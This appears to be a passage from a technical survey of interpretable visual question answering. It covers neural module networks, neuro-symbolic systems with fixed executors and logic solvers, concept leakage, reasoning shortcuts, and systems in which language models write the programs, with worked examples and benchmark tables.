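The first version scored 98.7% on CLEVR. When Mascharka and colleagues looked at its masks, they noticed faint attention on the background, which training had left alone because it did no harm to the answers. They added a small penalty on attention and, separately, made the grid finer, from 14 by 14 cells to 28 by 28, because the masks had blurred together objects that stood close to each other. They also measured how often the centre of a mask fell on the right object:

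| Version | Accuracy | Precision of masks | Recall of masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With penalty | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With penalty and finer grid | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Precision more than doubled while accuracy hardly changed, so the original system's high accuracy did not indicate how good its masks were. In the final version, a person can follow the search for an object through the masks but still cannot read the object's colour from the output of `Query`. TbD also depends fully on expert programs. Mascharka and colleagues trained its modules on the correct program for every question and used the program generator only at test time.

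### Running every module at once

The Stack Neural Module Network, or Stack-NMN, which Hu and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the all-or-nothing choice of a module with a gradual one. It has nine modules, including `Find`, `Transform` (which moves attention), `Compare` and one that does nothing, for programs that need fewer steps than the system allows. Each step goes as follows:

1. A controller, which is a recurrent network, gives every module a score based on the question and on the previous step. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
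2. The controller also weights the words of the question and passes the resulting mixture to all the modules. If "blue" has most of the weight, `Find` looks for blue things.
3. Every module runs, each on its own copy of the system's memory.
4. The system averages the resulting memories according to the module weights.

The memory is a *stack*, in which the last item added is the first one removed. A program such as `Compare(Find(), Transform(Find()))` needs a stack to keep the first result while it computes the second. The stack has L slots, A₁ to A_L, each holding one attention grid. A pointer *p*, a list of L numbers, marks the top of the stack with a 1 and has 0 everywhere else.

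To push a new grid *z* onto the stack, the system shifts the pointer up by one slot and then updates every slot:

Aᵢ ← Aᵢ (1 − pᵢ) + z pᵢ

Where pᵢ is 1, the new grid replaces the old contents, and where it is 0, nothing changes. To pop the top grid, the system computes

z = Σᵢ Aᵢ pᵢ

and shifts the pointer down by one. These operations use only multiplication and addition, so backpropagation can pass through them. If module *m* has weight w_m and leaves behind the stack A_m and the pointer p_m, the memory for the next step is

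A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Σ_m w_m⁽ᵗ⁾ A_m⁽ᵗ⁾

p⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = softmax( Σ_m w_m⁽ᵗ⁾ p_m⁽ᵗ⁾ )

`Answer` and `Compare` produce scores for the possible answers. The model again multiplies these scores by the module weights, then sums them over all steps to get the final scores.

This example of one step uses invented numbers and only two modules. The question is "How many objects are right of the blue object?" and the picture is divided into left, middle and right regions. The previous step found the blue object in the middle and pushed the resulting grid into slot 2. Slot 1 holds a uniform starting grid, which doesn't change here. The controller now focuses on the word "right" and gives `Transform` a score of 2.2 and `Find` a score of 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

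| | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Result of `Transform` | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Result of `Find` | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Weighted average | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |

`Transform` pops the grid from slot 2, moves the attention to the right and pushes the result back into slot 2. `Find` takes no input, so it leaves slot 2 unchanged and pushes a new grid, useless in this case, into slot 3. After averaging, the attention in slot 2 is mostly on the right-hand region, with a little still on the blue object.

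The softmax is meant to bring the pointer back close to a single 1. Applied as written, it would instead spread these numbers out to about 0.22, 0.54 and 0.24. Multiplying them by 10 first puts more than 0.99 on slot 2, so the method needs some scaling of this kind.

If the answer depends on the right-hand region, raising the weight of `Transform` from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the answer slightly better. Backpropagation can compute that effect directly, so training needs neither sampled programs nor a reward. However, every module has to run at every step.

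After training, the system put on average over 98% of the weight on one of its nine modules at each step, even without expert layouts, so its program is easier to read than a mixture of all nine would be. When Hu and colleagues tested the system with only the top module running at each step, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0% without expert layouts, and to 94.8% with them. A person who reads only the top modules therefore misses something that affects a few answers in every hundred.

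### Accuracy with and without expert layouts

Hu and colleagues compared the four systems on CLEVR. These are results from 2017 and 2018:

| System | With expert layouts | Without expert layouts |
|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Program generator and execution engine | 96.9% | does not converge |
| TbD | 99.1% | not supported |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |

The systems' scores are not directly comparable. N2NMN used an older vision network than the others, which may explain part of its lower score. The expert layouts also contained different amounts of information. TbD and the program generator have separate operations for finding a shape and finding a colour, while Stack-NMN has one `Find` module and must infer from the question what to look for. Comparing each system with and without expert layouts is more informative. Without them, N2NMN's score fell by 14.7 points and Stack-NMN's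 by 3.5, which is good evidence that the gradual choice of modules eases the deadlock.

Expert layouts made little difference to Stack-NMN's accuracy on questions about photographs. It scored 65.5% without them and 66.0% with them on the first version of VQA, and 64.1% without them and 64.0% with them on the second. The layouts for these datasets came from a grammatical parser, and most of the questions need few steps, so there was less to gain from copying them.

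A system with no distinct modules and no programs did better than Stack-NMN on CLEVR. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC, which repeats a single general-purpose cell 12 times. In each cell, a control unit focuses on some words of the question, a read unit retrieves information from the matching parts of the image, and a write unit adds it to a memory. MAC learned only from questions, images and answers, and scored 98.9%. With a tenth of the training questions it still scored 85.5%, while three other systems, including the program generator and execution engine, scored between 49.0% and 54.9%.

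Hudson and Manning argued that a fixed inventory of specialised modules makes a system rigid, and the accuracy figures on CLEVR support this. By 2018 the case for named modules had to rest on something other than accuracy, such as readability. MAC produces heatmaps over the image and the question at every step, and in Hudson and Manning's examples these move sensibly from one object to the next. But every step uses the same cell, so no step has a name to check it against, and a person has to guess from the words and regions in focus whether it is finding, comparing or counting. Hu and colleagues had people rate the steps of MAC and Stack-NMN, and the raters found Stack-NMN's clearer.

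Expert programs were easy to get for CLEVR because its questions were generated from programs. For most other questions, someone has to write the programs. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) gives this as a reason module networks were hard to extend to new tasks, and describes later systems in which a language model writes the program.

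## Leaving perception to a network and reasoning to fixed code

A few of the modules described so far, such as TbD's `And` and `Or`, have no learned parameters. Some systems go further and fix all the reasoning. A network turns the picture into a list of objects with named properties, and ordinary code or a logic solver does everything after that. Researchers call these systems *neuro-symbolic*. Training can't change what a `count` function in Python does, so to check an answer, a person only needs to check that the system described the picture correctly and turned the question into the right program.

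### A table of objects and a program

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system of this kind, NS-VQA, for CLEVR's pictures of simple shapes. One network finds the objects and records their properties in a table. Another translates the question into a program in CLEVR's own language. The executor is a set of Python functions, one for each operation, which run on the table and never use the picture. Here is an invented table, with each position reduced to one number that increases from left to right:

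| Object | Shape | Colour | Material | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | red | metal | large | 1 |
| 2 | sphere | blue | rubber | small | 3 |
| 3 | cylinder | green | metal | small | 5 |
| 4 | sphere | grey | metal | large | 7 |

For "How many metal things are left of the cylinder?", the executor finds the cylinder (object 3), takes everything to its left (objects 1 and 2), keeps what is metal (object 1) and counts, giving the answer 1. If the network had recorded the blue sphere as metal, the answer would be 2, and a person could find the mistake by comparing the table with the picture.

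Yi and colleagues trained the scene network on 4,000 generated images labelled with each object's outline, properties and position. They first trained the question network to reproduce a few expert programs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for right answers. With 270 expert programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, the system scored 99.8%. It scored 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90. Johnson and colleagues' system, which used learned modules, had needed thousands of programs and still scored below 99.8%.

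NS-VQA's programs were also more often correct. It recovered 88% of the true programs with 500 expert programs, while Johnson and colleagues' system recovered about half with 9,000 and tended to reach right answers through long, wrong programs. NS-VQA's fixed functions can't adapt to a wrong program as learned modules can, so a wrong program is more likely to give a wrong answer and receive no reward.

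The method requires a label for every property of every object in the training images, which is easy to provide only when a computer draws the pictures. Its advantage also shrank on questions that people had written about CLEVR images, where NS-VQA's best score, 67.8%, was only about one point above the older system's. On scenes from the game Minecraft, it reached 87.3%, and most of its errors came from objects largely hidden behind others.

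### Learning the concepts from answers

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, used neither the property labels nor the expert programs. Their system, NS-CL, learns what "red" looks like from questions and answers. It still needs an object detector, which they trained on 4,000 images with boxes around the objects but no labels for their properties.

For each object, a network produces a list of features. Each attribute, such as shape, has a small learned operator that maps these features to a vector, and each concept, such as "cube", has a learned vector of its own in the same space. The probability that object *o* is a cube depends on how closely the two vectors align:

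P(o is a cube) = σ( (cos(ShapeOf(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ )

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ and τ are constants. If γ is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, a cosine of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.95, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.12.

The executor is fixed, as in NS-VQA, but it passes on a probability for each object instead of a definite list of objects. Backpropagation can therefore carry the answer's error back through the program to the concept vectors. The program is still a discrete choice, so the question network is trained with reinforcement learning.

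This brings back the deadlock between programs and modules, with concepts in place of modules. Mao and colleagues got around it with a *curriculum*, which starts with easy examples:

1. Questions about single objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?", in scenes with at most three objects.
2. Questions about relations, such as how many cubes are behind the sphere.
3. More complex questions, with the perception network held fixed.
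4. Further training of all the parts together.

They found the curriculum essential. NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR with 5,000 training images, less than a tenth of the dataset. With a full tenth of the dataset, TbD scored 54.2% and MAC 67.3%. NS-CL also classified the objects' properties with about 99% accuracy and recovered more than 99.9% of the programs, so its correct answers mostly came from correct steps. It was less accurate on spatial relations, because no CLEVR question asks directly how two objects are positioned relative to each other.

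The concepts can be reused because they are separate from the programs. Mao and colleagues taught the system to match captions to images by training only a new sentence parser. The system was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary network. But on photographs it only roughly matched MAC, and its programs again came from a grammatical parser.

### Rules for a logic solver

Other researchers replace the Python functions with rules in *answer-set programming* (ASP). The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver works out which sets of conclusions are consistent with all of them. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, show how handwritten rules answer "Is the frisbee yellow?" about a photograph. With the names spelled out, the two rules for the last step are:

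`yes(Step) :- check(Step, Earlier, Attribute, Value), selected(Earlier, Object), has(Object, Attribute, Value).`

`no(Step) :- check(Step, Earlier, Attribute, Value), not yes(Step).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The answer is "yes" if any object that the earlier step selected has the property, and "no" otherwise. A reader can see from the rules that one yellow frisbee among several is enough, and that a picture without a frisbee gives "no" instead of an error. Finding this out about a learned module would take experiments. The rules are also the same for every question, so a person has to read them only once.

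A solver can keep several readings of a picture open, too. Eiter, Higuera and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering*, let it choose among all the descriptions of an object that the detector scored above a threshold, with a penalty for the less likely ones. Suppose the detector slightly prefers "blue" for a red cylinder and the question is "What shape is the red object?" If the cylinder is blue, no answer follows, so the solver takes it to be red and answers "cylinder". Eiter and colleagues tested this on 15,000 CLEVR questions, using the correct programs:

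| Detector training | Readings per object | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 rounds | best only | 64.4% | 17.6% | 18.0% |
| 25 rounds | several | 84.1% | 13.5% | 2.4% |
| 200 rounds | best only | 97.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 200 rounds | several | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The extra readings help a lot when the detector is poor, but make no difference when it is good. They also reduce interpretability, because the solver is designed as if every question had an answer. If a question refers to a red object and there isn't one, the solver may select an unlikely reading in which a blue cylinder is red. The derivation will then contain a false fact that the detector had ranked second.

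### Rules written by language models

Handwritten rule sets for these datasets contain around 60 rules, and new kinds of question require new rules. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) used language models to write rules. The researchers deleted every rule that mentioned one operation, then gave a model the remaining rules and an example that could no longer be answered with those rules. The solver tested each proposal. If a proposal had a syntax error or gave a wrong answer, the model received that feedback and tried again. New rules also had to give right answers on the earlier examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro restored full accuracy for all nine CLEVR operations tested, and models typically needed only one to four examples.

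The new rules were sometimes hard to read because OpenAI's GPT-4o often added rules that did nothing, on average nearly nine for CLEVR's `unique` operation. To prune these, Eiter and colleagues left out each rule in turn and checked whether the answers to a sample of questions changed. Their published procedure then deletes all the rules that seemed useless at once, so if two rules do the same job, it can delete both.

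Higuera Ruiz and colleagues gave the models an empty file, a solver and one hour. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all wrote rules that scored 100% on CLEVR. On GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, their rules scored between 92.8% and 98.8%, while a handwritten set scored 77.5%. GPT-5 scored only 41.8% on GQA, largely because its rules gave no answer to many questions. The handwritten GQA set has 57 rules, Sonnet's had 175 on average and Opus's had 343. A person can still read each rule, but checking 343 takes much more work than checking 57. Both 2026 projects took their scenes and questions from the datasets' annotations, so their scores measure the rules, not perception.

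### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A *concept bottleneck model* is the one-step case of this design. One network predicts scores for a list of human-named concepts, and a second part computes the label from those scores alone. For example, a model that grades arthritis from X-rays might first predict "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the grade changes. Every input goes through the same step, so there is no program. The second part is usually learned, often as a simple weighted sum.

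The bottleneck is supposed to let through only the named concepts, but a score between 0 and 1 can carry more than its name suggests. This is called *concept leakage*. Take an invented model with a single concept, "red", that has to say whether a shape is a circle:

| Picture | Score for "red" | Score rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.95 | 1 |
| Red square | 0.85 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0.15 | 0 |
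| Blue square | 0.05 | 0 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so a test of the concept would find it perfectly accurate. But a flexible second part can learn that 0.95 and 0.15 mean "circle", and so get every label right from a concept that has nothing to do with shape. Corrections also become unreliable, because a person who raises the red square's score to 0.95 to confirm that it is red changes the answer to "circle".

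Training both parts together on the final label encourages leakage, especially when the list of concepts is too short for the task. Rounding the scores stops it in this example, but then the model can't tell circles from squares, which at least makes the missing concept obvious. Rounding also blocks backpropagation, so the two parts usually have to train separately. NS-VQA's table contains only words such as "red" in its colour column, so this kind of leakage can't happen. It can happen in NS-CL, which passes probabilities, although NS-CL has no learned layer after the concepts that could decode those probabilities.

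### Right rules, wrong concepts

A concept the network learns can also mean something entirely different from what was intended. Training only on the final label doesn't determine what each concept means, just as it doesn't determine what each module does, so the network can learn any concepts that lead the rules to the right label. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

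One of their examples uses pictures of handwritten digits and a fixed rule that adds them. The training data are a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. If the network reads each digit separately, it could read 4 as 6, 5 as 3, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments fit the labels, and 59 of them are wrong.

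More data can help here. A 4 and a 2 with the label 6 reduces the 60 assignments to 6, and two 4s with the label 8 leave only the correct one. But in other tasks, even complete data leave wrong assignments. Suppose each picture shows two digits, each 0 or 1, and the label is their *parity*, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads both digits together could learn this:

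| True digits | Digits as read | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Each of the four pictures has two readings that give the right label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments, and 15 are wrong. If one network reads each digit separately, the only wrong assignment left is the one in which every 0 is read as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, and more pictures with parity labels will never rule it out.

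If M combinations of concepts share a label, they multiply the number of assignments by M to the power M. For sums of two digits from 0 to 9, with every pair in the training data, there are more than 10⁷⁸ possible assignments if the network reads both digits together. There is only one if it reads them separately, because the sum of a digit and itself fixes that digit's value.

Shortcuts matter more when the concepts are about safety. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights always stops when it should, so its accuracy is perfect, but its explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian is that the light is red. If engineers use the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. A formal proof that the car always stops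 for pedestrians would also be worthless, because it would apply only to what the network labels as a pedestrian.

Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts turn up in many neuro-symbolic benchmarks under ordinary training, though it is hard to say how common they are in real applications. They show that a shortcut in which the network is certain of its readings works equally well with every method of applying the rules that they consider, so changing the logic does not remove it. Marconato, Vergari and Teso (2023) had earlier concluded, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, that shortcuts cast doubt on the interpretability of existing neuro-symbolic systems. That seems right for systems that learn their concepts only from final labels, but it applies much less to NS-VQA, which learned its concepts from labels for the concepts themselves.

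### Ruling out wrong concepts

The parity example shows how much different kinds of extra supervision can do. The first row below gives Marconato and colleagues' counts, and the others follow from the same reasoning:

| Training signal | Wrong assignments, digits read together | Wrong assignments, digits read separately |
|---|---|---|
| Parity only | 15 | 1 |
| Parity, plus the correct digits for pictures of "0, 1" | 7 | 0 |
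| Parity, plus a second task: are both digits 1? | 3 | 0 |
| Parity, plus the correct digits for all pictures | 0 | 0 |

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but the labels have to cover the right cases. Marconato and Teso (2023) discuss the limits of concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. One such limit appeared in NS-VQA, which Yi and colleagues trained on images in which cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four. Every object had a correct shape label, yet the network learned to recognise shape by colour. When the colours were swapped, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%. Further training on 1,000 labelled images with the new colours raised it to 98.9%, but accuracy on the old colours dropped to 64.9%. Training on labelled images of both kinds gave at least 99% on each. Giving the shape network greyscale images instead raised accuracy on the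 swapped colours to 98.4% without any labelled examples of them.

Training on several tasks at once helps because a wrong concept that suits one rule often fails another. The car's confusion would reduce its accuracy if the training data included the ambulance's rule. This probably explains why NS-CL learned its concepts so well without labels for them. CLEVR's questions cover the same colours and shapes in many different ways, and the answer to "What color is the cylinder?" is practically a label for the concept. NS-CL did worse on spatial relations, which had no such questions.

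Developers can also avoid training the concepts on the task's labels. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, give a general vision-language model a few worked examples and prompt it only to name what is in a picture, such as the numbers 640 and 280. A logic circuit compiled from the rules then computes the sum, 920. The model doesn't learn what a 6 looks like from the final label, so the label can't push it towards a shortcut. The model can still misread a picture, and it must already be able to recognise the concepts, which is likely for digits but less so for a specialist's X-rays.

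When labels are scarce, a model can at least show which concepts it is unsure of. Marconato and colleagues describe methods that do this by combining several shortcuts. In the car example, one version of the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, and another classifies every red light as a pedestrian. An equal mixture of the two gives each concept a probability of one half, but the car still stops with certainty, since either concept is enough. Only one interpretation of green lights fits the data, so the model stays certain about them. The uncertainty doesn't correct the concepts, but a developer can use it to see that pedestrians and red lights are the ones to label.

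## Letting a language model write the program

Each earlier way of turning a question into a program had a drawback. Hand-written grammar rules failed on long questions, trained program generators needed expert programs to learn from, and reinforcement learning without those programs often got stuck. By 2022, language models trained on public code could write short programs from a description of the task. A developer could give such a model a list of functions and a question and get back a program, without training a program generator.

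Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi built one of the first such systems, VisProg (2022). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 some example questions with their programs, and GPT-3 then wrote a similar program for a new question. Each line of a VisProg program calls one module and stores the result, as in `BOX0=LOC(image=IMAGE, object='muffin')` and then `ANSWER0=COUNT(box=BOX0)`. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on code, to write ordinary Python with loops, conditions and arithmetic. In both systems the modules are pretrained models or plain code, so a new task requires no training.

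### One question, from functions to answer

ViperGPT's prompt gives Codex a specification of each function: what it takes, what it returns, what it is for and some examples of its use. Codex doesn't see how the functions work inside. Most of them pass the job to a pretrained model:

| Function | Job | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `find`, `exists` | Locate things that match a noun phrase, or check that there are any | GLIP, an object detector |
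| `verify_property` | Check whether an object has a property | X-VLM, which scores how well text fits an image |
| `compute_depth` | Estimate the depth of a region | MiDaS |
| `simple_query` | Answer a basic question about a region | BLIP-2, a vision-language model |
| `llm_query` | Supply general knowledge | GPT-3 |
| `distance` | Measure the distance between two regions in pixels | None, only Python |

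One of Surís and colleagues' questions is "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" With shorter variable names, the program that Codex wrote is

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

and its execution trace is

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| `image.find("muffin")` | 8 regions of the picture |
| `image.find("kid")` | 2 regions of the picture |
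| `8 // 2` | 4 |

A person who doubts the answer can check whether each of the eight regions contains a muffin. This is worth doing even when the answer is right, because `//` divides and rounds down, so the program would still have returned 4 if GLIP had found nine muffins.

Surís and colleagues write that their design "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true in that Python runs the lines shown and the answer comes from the values in the trace. GLIP, the detector behind `find`, also learned to detect objects before it was used in this system, so training on the end task could not shift part of another module's job into `find`, as happened in Subramanian and colleagues' network. But the guarantee doesn't cover what happens inside each function. If `find("muffin")` returns a cupcake, the code doesn't show why.

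ViperGPT answered 48.1% of GQA's questions about photographs correctly, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2 alone. Systems trained on GQA did much better, scoring up to 72.1%. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, ViperGPT scored 51.9% and BLIP-2 scored 45.9%. One OK-VQA question was what the live version of a toy does in the winter. The best monolithic model answered "ski", while ViperGPT's program identified the toy as a bear and then queried GPT-3 about what bears do in winter.

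### How much of the work one call does

BLIP-2 can answer whole questions by itself, so ViperGPT's lead over it might owe little to ViperGPT's programs. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) tested this in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*. They noticed that Surís and colleagues had chosen a different set of functions for each benchmark. When they gave Codex the full list every time, ViperGPT's average lead of 8.7 points over BLIP-2 on GQA and OK-VQA became a deficit of 0.8 points. The 8.7-point figure is somewhat inflated because it compares ViperGPT's published scores with a new run of BLIP-2 that did worse than the published one. Against BLIP-2's published scores, the original lead was 4.7 points.

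They then removed BLIP-2 from the list, and in another test removed everything except BLIP-2. The table gives two scores for each benchmark. "Matched" means the answer had to match human answers almost word for word, and "judged" means a language model decided whether it was correct.

| System | GQA, matched | GQA, judged | OK-VQA, matched | OK-VQA, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 41.9 | 51.1 | 40.8 | 59.5 |
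| ViperGPT, all functions | 44.0 | 52.6 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 31.8 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 49.6 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 39.0 | 47.8 | 36.4 | 53.8 |
| Follow-up questions in English | 37.1 | 47.7 | 28.5 | 45.1 |

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 84% of its judged performance on open-ended questions and 87% of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the other functions can make up for the missing one. The 84% depends heavily on the judge, though. Under word matching, removing BLIP-2 lowered the OK-VQA score from 37.2 to 7.7. Word matching is too strict, since it rejects "riding a horse" when the expected answer is "horseback riding", and in a sample of disagreements the judge was right 93% of the time. But that sample came from systems other than the version without BLIP-2, so it is hard to say how much performance that version kept.

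With only BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 95% of its judged performance on open-ended questions and did better than the full system on multiple-choice ones. In this version, the program was often a single call to BLIP-2.

The method in the last row of the table uses English instead of Python. A language model generates one follow-up question at a time, BLIP-2 answers it, and the language model eventually answers the original question. On GQA, OK-VQA and a third open-ended benchmark, this method reached 92% of the performance of the ViperGPT version that used only BLIP-2. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, it beat that version by 4 and 17 points. Python was therefore not necessary for the accuracy, at least on these benchmarks.

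A program explains more to its reader when each call contains less of the original question. Each call in the muffin program contains one noun, and the counting and division are visible in the code. A program that passes the entire question to `simple_query` is just as faithful but explains nothing, because a single call answers the whole question, as the catch-all module did in the text systems.

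### Mistakes that travel through the program

A program with many calls has the opposite problem, because one wrong reading can spoil the answer. Chen and colleagues tested a version of ViperGPT with newer models on sums of two handwritten numbers. The programs were correct, but accuracy fell from 19.71% for three-digit numbers to 1.92% for five-digit numbers and 0.04% for seven-digit numbers. They attribute this mainly to the object detector, which often failed to find the digits. If the chance of misreading each digit had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen only to about 2% at seven digits, so individual readings must also have become less accurate in the more crowded images.

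The same system did well on a task with coloured shapes, where the detector worked, scoring 96.56% with three objects and 84.70% with seven. Chen and colleagues' own system, which has the logic circuit, got 52.06% of the seven-digit sums right. It used the same vision-language model as ViperGPT but had no separate detector.

Some mistakes arise when a program turns an uncertain reading into a definite yes or no. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, keep the uncertainty. A language model writes the Python, a detector proposes boxes, and a vision-language model answers a small question about each box, such as whether the object in it is brown. The program receives a score instead of a yes or no:

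s = e^logit(Yes) / (e^logit(Yes) + e^logit(No))

A logit is the raw number that a language model assigns to a possible next word. If "Yes" has a logit of 2 and "No" has a logit of 0, the score is 0.88. In the program, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a score from 1. Suppose the task is to find the big brown dog, with these invented scores:

| | Brown | Big | Brown and big |
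|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Second dog | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A program that accepts only scores above 0.5 finds no brown dog and has nothing to return, whereas NePTune picks the first dog. The drawback is that familiar words in NePTune's code lose their usual meaning. Its `count` adds up the scores, so ten objects that each score 0.1 for "red" add as much to the total as one object that is certainly red.

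### Training and testing the program writer

Codex had no practice on the tasks it wrote programs for. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to write programs in a small language of set operations. When a user asks which of the noodles on a shelf has the most calories, the model writes

`SELECT(MAX(CALORIES), FILTER(objects, class='noodles'))`

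The executor finds five packets of noodles, reads their calories from the packaging or looks them up, and returns the soba, with 240.

Cheng and colleagues compared two rewards for reinforcement learning. The first depended only on the final answer, and it produced 86.1% right answers, but only 79.5% of the programs matched the expert's exactly. So for at least 6.6% of the questions, a program that differed from the expert's gave the right answer. Some of these programs may have been equivalent to the expert's, but others may have been right by luck. For instance, without the filter for noodles, the program above still gives the right answer whenever the item with the most calories on the shelf is a packet of noodles.

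The second reward also scores the steps. It compares the set of objects that a step returns with the set that the expert's step returns, and divides the number of objects in both sets by the number in at least one. If a step should return objects 1, 2 and 3 but returns 2, 3 and 4, it earns 2/4, or 0.5. With this reward, 95.1% of the programs matched and 93.8% of the answers were right. Giving the executor perfect object detections raised accuracy only to 95.1%, which suggests that the programs are now the main source of error, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that perception is. Their method also brings back an old requirement, expert programs for the 80,000 training questions.

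A system can also test a program before relying on it. In Liu, Jin and Li (2026), in *VisualCoding*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one program for each family of tasks, such as mazes or jigsaws, instead of one for each question. It proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes a program and runs it on labelled training images.
2. It sees which answers were wrong, along with error messages and intermediate images, and revises the program.
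3. The system works out from the training results when the program's answers are reliable, for instance only when a certain measurement is strong enough.
4. The program is then fixed. On a new image, the system returns the program's answer if it passes the reliability check, and otherwise lets the model work on the question as usual.

For one maze task, the resulting program converts the picture into a grid and searches for the route with the fewest turns. A person can read this program once and know how the system will handle every maze it accepts. ViperGPT's programs are shorter, but a person has to read a new one for every question.

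### Comparison with models that answer directly

Current vision-language models do much better than the early program systems on standard questions, without writing any program. InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.25% on CLEVR without any training on the task, whereas ViperGPT scored 36.05%. Programs can still help, depending on the task and on the model underneath. The first three rows below come from Kamali and Kordjamshidi and the other four from Liu and colleagues:

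| Benchmark | Model | Answering directly | With programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | InternVL2.5-8B | 90.3% | 92.7% |
| CLEVR | Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.6% | 82.6% |
| Finding a described person in video-game scenes | InternVL2.5-8B | 7.0% | 69.7% |
| PuzzleVQA (abstract patterns) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.6% | 98.6% |
| GameQA (questions about games) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 82.5% |
| TIR-Bench (tasks that require manipulating the image) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.9% | 76.3% |
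| MIRA (problems that people solve by drawing) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 47.1% |

On CLEVR, NePTune's programs raised InternVL2.5's accuracy on counting questions from 74.6% to 87.1% but lowered it from 98.6% to 91.9% on questions that compare two objects' attributes. Qwen2-VL scored higher without the programs, probably because it was worse at the small questions they depend on. The improvement on video-game scenes is so large that the score without programs may mostly reflect trouble with marking positions in unfamiliar images, not with reasoning.

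Part of Gemini's improvement came from tools. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it scored 61.0% when answering directly, 66.8% as an agent that could use visual tools and write code, and 76.1% with the tested programs of VisualCoding, which also had labelled training examples. Of 194 TIR-Bench questions that the agent got wrong in all four attempts, the programs handled 88 and answered 81 correctly.

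Cheng and colleagues report a much larger gap, 93.8% for their system against 38.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model about ten times the size. Giving the larger model the same product information raised its score only to 42.1% on a subset of the questions. But their model had trained on 80,000 examples of these questions and the larger model had not, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of programs alone. A fairer test would train the same small model to answer the same questions directly.

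Sometimes a model's main obstacle is the form in which it receives visual information. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) convert the output of vision tools into short structured texts, which they call Perception Programs, although nothing executes them. For a depth map, the text divides the picture into a grid, gives the range of depths in each cell and lists which cells are in front of their neighbours. On questions that require combining several views of a scene, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 41.35% from the images alone, 45.11% with the tool's output added as an image and 86.47% with the same output as text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.12%, 33.83% and 63.91% in the same three conditions. A person can read the text and check it against the picture, but the step from the text to the answer takes place inside the model.

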